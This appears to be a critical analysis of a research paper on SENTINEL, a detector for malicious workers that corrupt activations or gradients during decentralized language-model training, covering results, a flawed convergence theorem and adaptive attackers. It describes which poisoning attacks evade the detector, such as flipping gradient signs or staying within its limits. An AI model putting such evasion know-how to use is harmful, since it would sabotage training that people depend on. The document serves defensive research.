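Here p is the number of stages, d is the number of workers at each stage, and δ is the acceptable chance that any stage lacks an honest majority. With 16 stages, eight workers per stage and δ = 5 percent, the right-hand side is 64 − 77, or −13, so the formula gives no guarantee for the standard setup. With 16 workers per stage, it allows 19 attackers among 256 workers. The formula underestimates the true tolerance, but an operator who recruits strangers would still need many more copies of each stage than the main experiment had.

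### Results on three datasets

SENTINEL did very well against corrupted activations. Across 12 kinds of corruption on C4, its F1 score ranged from 88 to 100, and it scored 100 on nine of them. The final loss was between 3.81 and 3.84 with SENTINEL, and between 3.89 and 11.76 without it. A model would get a loss of 11.76 by guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary.

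The results for gradients were much less consistent. SENTINEL detected every worker that sent zeros, random values, old gradients or gradients with strong added noise. It never detected a worker that reversed its gradients or flipped the signs of 1, 10 or 30 percent of their entries. The final loss in those four runs was between 3.89 and 3.99, about the same as without a detector and higher than the 3.82 reached without an attack.

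The other two datasets gave similar results, except that on FineWeb SENTINEL banned many honest workers when attackers flipped 10 percent of their activations' signs, which lowered F1 to 67.6. On OpenWebText, SENTINEL caught a few of the workers that flipped gradient signs. With 1 percent of signs flipped, precision was 12.1 percent and recall was 16.7 percent, which is consistent with banning 4 of 24 attackers and 29 honest workers. The final loss was 3.990, slightly worse than the 3.957 without SENTINEL.

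Dolatabadi and colleagues report precision and recall of 0 percent for the missed gradient attacks on C4, so honest workers may have been banned there too. Precision is 0 percent if all the banned workers were honest, but researchers often also write 0 percent when no workers were banned. Publishing the number of bans would show which happened.

### Mixed attacks and larger models

The mixed attacks were a harder test, with three of eight workers malicious at each attacked stage and all of them starting at the same time. Later tests used mixed attacks on activations only, with other models. These include two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token:

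| Model and dataset | Precision | Recall | Final loss | Loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 0.6B, C4 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Llama-3, 0.6B, FineWeb | 81.8% | 92.3% | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| Llama-3, 0.6B, OpenWebText | 91.9% | 87.2% | 3.784 | 3.778 |
| Llama-4, 0.4B, FineWeb-EDU | 73.5% | 92.3% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 1B, FineWeb-EDU | 94.6% | 97.2% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
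| Llama-3, 4B, FineWeb | 94.9% | 68.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

Most of these losses are close enough to the attack-free losses that chance could explain the difference. On FineWeb, SENTINEL apparently caught 36 of 39 attackers, as it did on C4, and banned eight honest workers. On OpenWebText, it seems to have caught 34 and banned three honest workers.

The mixture-of-experts tests are useful because they reused the 0.6B model's detection settings unchanged. For other setups, Dolatabadi and colleagues chose settings through preliminary experiments, and those settings vary widely. The target false alarm rate ranges from 0.01 to 1 percent for each activation test and from 0.1 to 5 percent for gradients. A new model might therefore need its own tuning to match the main results.

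A model with 1.2 billion parameters, which received less tuning, had the weakest results. It ran on 64 workers, with three of eight malicious at each attacked stage. SENTINEL caught every worker that sent random values or subtle noise, but none that added ordinary noise to their activations or gradients. It also caught every worker that sent delayed activations, but only 37.5 percent of the workers it flagged in that test were malicious, giving an F1 score of 54.5.

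Flagging every worker would have given exactly the same result for delayed activations. This model has eight stages, three of which run on trusted machines. The other five have 40 workers, including 15 attackers (37.5 percent). If SENTINEL did ban all 40, the final loss was still only slightly higher than without an attack (3.774 compared with 3.723), perhaps because some of the bans came late in the run. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the detector treated honest workers correctly.

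In a run with a 4-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers, and the loss was 0.046 higher than without an attack. The run covered only the start of training, processing about 490 million tokens, or 0.12 per parameter. A common guideline for training language models is about 20 tokens per parameter. It is still unknown how the thresholds would perform on a model of this size late in training.

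The most realistic test used SWARM with 128 workers on separate cloud machines, and was limited to 2,500 steps by the expense. SENTINEL banned no honest workers, but its recall was 75 percent for mixed gradient attacks and 66.7 percent when the mixture also included activation attacks. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the low recall to attacks that were too weak to disrupt training.

### Repeated seeds and simultaneous attackers

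Most of these figures come from a single run. Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated two activation attacks with five seeds each, changing the starting weights and the choice of malicious workers. Recall was 100 percent in every run. For delayed activations, the average F1 was 99.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the final loss was 3.843 ± 0.008. For subtle noise, the average F1 was 100 and the final loss was 3.832 ± 0.004.

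The main experiment's result for delayed activations doesn't fit these numbers well. Its F1 was 94.1, which would average only 98.8 with four perfect runs, so it can't have been one of the five repeats. The repeats are consistent with one false ban in total, while the main run apparently had three. Either results vary more than the five repeats suggest, or something else differed between the runs. The repeats also used attacks that SENTINEL detects easily, so they don't show how much its results vary for the gradient attacks it detects slowly or not at all.

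A separate test varied how many attackers acted at once. Three of the eight workers were malicious and added subtle noise to the activations. SENTINEL stayed effective with up to 60 percent of the attackers active together, but false alarms increased considerably above that. One possible reason is that SENTINEL clears the flags in a stage when they cover more than half of its workers. If all three attackers are active and flagged, two false flags are enough to trigger this rule, and the corrupted values then enter the running average.

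### Compared with doing the work twice

Dolatabadi and colleagues compare SENTINEL with the duplicated work that Lu and colleagues proposed, using the mixed attacks on OpenWebText. They credit duplication with perfect precision and recall at 6,483 tokens per second, compared with 12,966 for SENTINEL.

The figures for duplication are probably calculated rather than measured, since one speed is exactly half the other and the paper describes the comparison as conceptual. Perfect detection is also optimistic, because when two copies disagree, someone still has to find out which one is wrong, and two malicious workers assigned to check each other could agree on a false result.

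Halving the speed also raises the loss that a model can reach in a given time. Without an attack, the 0.6B model reached a loss of 3.82 on C4 after 5,000 steps and 3.35 after 30,000. If each doubling of training lowers the loss by the same amount, halving the training raises it by about 0.18. This is a rough estimate from two runs, but it allows SENTINEL and duplication to be compared by their effect on loss. Against mixed attacks on C4 and OpenWebText, SENTINEL finished within 0.01 of the attack-free loss, a far smaller increase than the estimate for duplication. It missed workers that flipped 1 or 10 percent of their gradients' signs, and the loss was 0.16 to 0.17 higher, about the same increase as estimated for duplication.

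Repeating only a random sample of the work, as in the scheme of Gorbunov and colleagues, would take much less computation than repeating all of it. Sampling could complement SENTINEL by finding attacks that damage training slowly. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject sampling because some attacks ruin training within a few steps, before a sample is likely to include them, but SENTINEL already catches those attacks. If trusted machines repeated 1 percent of each worker's updates, a worker that corrupted every update would first be checked after 100 steps on average, and the extra computation would be about 1 percent.

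### How much harm undetected corruption does

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the corruption SENTINEL misses has little effect on the model. They plot F1 against loss for more than 75 attack setups and conclude that it catches the most harmful attacks. This is true at the extremes. On C4, it caught every attacker in all the runs where the loss would otherwise have been above 4.3. Among less destructive attacks, harm and recall don't go together nearly as well:

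| Corruption on C4 | Loss without SENTINEL | Recall | Loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to activations | 3.892 | 91.7% | 3.830 |
| Reversed gradients | 3.893 | 0% | 3.893 |
| Gradients, 30% of signs flipped | 3.933 | 0% | 3.944 |
| Gradients replaced by zeros | 3.942 | 100% | 3.829 |
| Gradients, 1% of signs flipped | 3.982 | 0% | 3.990 |
| Gradients, 10% of signs flipped | 3.994 | 0% | 3.982 |
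| Reversed activations | 4.109 | 100% | 3.824 |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 4.174 | 79.2% | 3.954 |

SENTINEL stopped nearly all the workers that added noise to their activations, the least harmful attack, but none of those that flipped gradient signs, which did more damage. With a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82, the model gives the correct next token about 16 percent less probability on average (geometric mean). The model can still learn, but the difference isn't negligible.

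Smaller changes sometimes did more harm. Flipping 1 percent of the gradient's signs did more damage than flipping 30 percent, which did more than reversing the whole gradient. The order was the same on all three datasets, so it probably wasn't due to chance. A limit on how far an update may move therefore won't necessarily catch the most harmful corruption.

Missed attackers also raised the loss in other setups. With 256 workers, SENTINEL caught only 25.6 percent of the workers that added noise to their activations. The loss was 3.98, compared with 3.90 in the runs where it caught every attacker with no false bans. In a 30,000-step run with a smaller GPT-2-style model on C4, recall was 86.1 percent and the loss was 3.747, almost 0.1 above the attack-free result. After the same number of steps, the 0.6B model was within 0.01 of its attack-free loss on each dataset.

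### What the convergence theorem proves

Dolatabadi and colleagues also support their claim with a theorem about training under undetected corruption. It uses this limit:

ε ≤ τ / (L(1 + γ))

Here ε is the largest distance by which a malicious worker moves its activations from their correct values, τ is the threshold, and γ is the share of malicious workers at the stage. L is the score's Lipschitz constant, which means that moving the activations or the running average by a distance x changes the score by at most Lx.

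To derive the limit, suppose that a share γ of the workers each move their activations by at most ε. The average over the stage then moves by at most γε. The running average is a weighted average of these averages, so it also moves by at most γε. Since the score compares the activations with the running average, it changes by at most Lε + Lγε = L(1 + γ)ε. If this is no larger than τ, the corruption raises no alarm. The calculation leaves out the normal distance between honest activations and the average, so τ here means the threshold minus that distance.

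With L = 1, γ = 0.25 and τ = 2, the limit is 1.6, and every change up to that size passes. Dolatabadi and colleagues then treat the limit as the largest change that can pass, which doesn't follow. L only limits how much the score can rise, and a large change may not raise it at all. Suppose the running average is zero, an honest gradient has length 10, and the score is the plain distance from the gradient to the average. Reversing the gradient moves it by 20, but the score is still 10.

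The choice of L shows the same problem. If L = 1 is a valid Lipschitz constant for the score, so is L = 1,000, because a larger constant only allows faster change. Using L = 1,000 would lower the limit from 1.6 to 0.0016 without changing the detector, but the largest change that can pass the detector can't depend on which valid constant is used.

Proving that the detector catches larger changes would require a lower bound on how strongly the score responds to them. Plain distance has such a bound, but it is loose. In the example, the honest gradient lies 10 from the average, and the room of 2 lets an update lie up to 12 from it. A corrupted update that passes can therefore be at most 22 away from the honest one, which is almost 14 times as large as 1.6. The same reasoning works for SENTINEL's mean absolute difference. The sign flip ratio doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because an entry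 near zero can change sign by moving an arbitrarily small distance, so no finite L exists.

The rest of the theorem turns the limit on activations into a limit on the error in the parameter gradient, ζ = γGτ / (L(1 + γ)). G measures how much the model can amplify the error on its way to the gradient. It can be large for early stages. If each of 14 later stages could amplify an error by a factor of 1.5, together they could amplify it about 290 times. The conclusion is that the average squared length of the gradient over T steps is at most

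(ℓ₀ − ℓ*) / (αT) + (Cζ² + Dσ²) / α

where ℓ₀ is the loss at the start, ℓ* is a value that the loss can never go below, and σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise from using small batches. The constants α, C and D depend on the learning rate, the momentum and the smoothness of the loss. As training continues, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second remains. Without corruption or momentum, the formula reduces to a standard result for gradient descent.

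If undetected changes were limited to ε, training would settle where the gradient is small, and a tighter threshold would make the gradient smaller. But a small gradient means only that the model has nearly stopped improving. This can happen at a high loss, so the theorem doesn't limit how much worse the final model may be.

The theorem also describes a simpler system than the one in the experiments. It assumes a fixed threshold, whereas SENTINEL recalculates its limits from the last 100 steps. Corrupted updates that pass could widen those limits, and the original τ would then no longer apply. The theorem assumes gradient descent with momentum, while the experiments use AdamW. It also assumes that workers are honest when they average their parameter gradients, which SENTINEL doesn't check. Such gaps between proofs and practice are an old problem. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*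 (2019) reported that several robust aggregation rules had done little against model poisoning, and that their guarantees may depend on assumptions that often don't hold.

### Attackers who know the rule

Corruption that stays within the normal spread of honest updates can still damage a model, so a detector also needs tests against attackers who know how it works. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the detector SENTINEL this way, once on activations and once on gradients. A quarter of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious, and they used their knowledge of how SENTINEL calculates its running average to make their updates look normal. SENTINEL caught all of them without banning an honest worker. The final losses were 3.835 and 3.818, compared with about 7.78 in both tests without SENTINEL. The researchers explain that each attacker sees only part of the data behind the true average,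 so it can't reproduce that average accurately.

This is a good result against these attacks, but they were not subtle. A loss of 7.78 is as bad as the loss from sending random activations. The workers that flipped gradient signs escaped detection without using any knowledge of SENTINEL. A more demanding test would give attackers the current limits and let them change their behaviour whenever SENTINEL flagged them. Recall would then be a poor measure of the detector, because an attacker that stays within every limit is never caught. A better measure would be how much such an attacker could raise the final loss.
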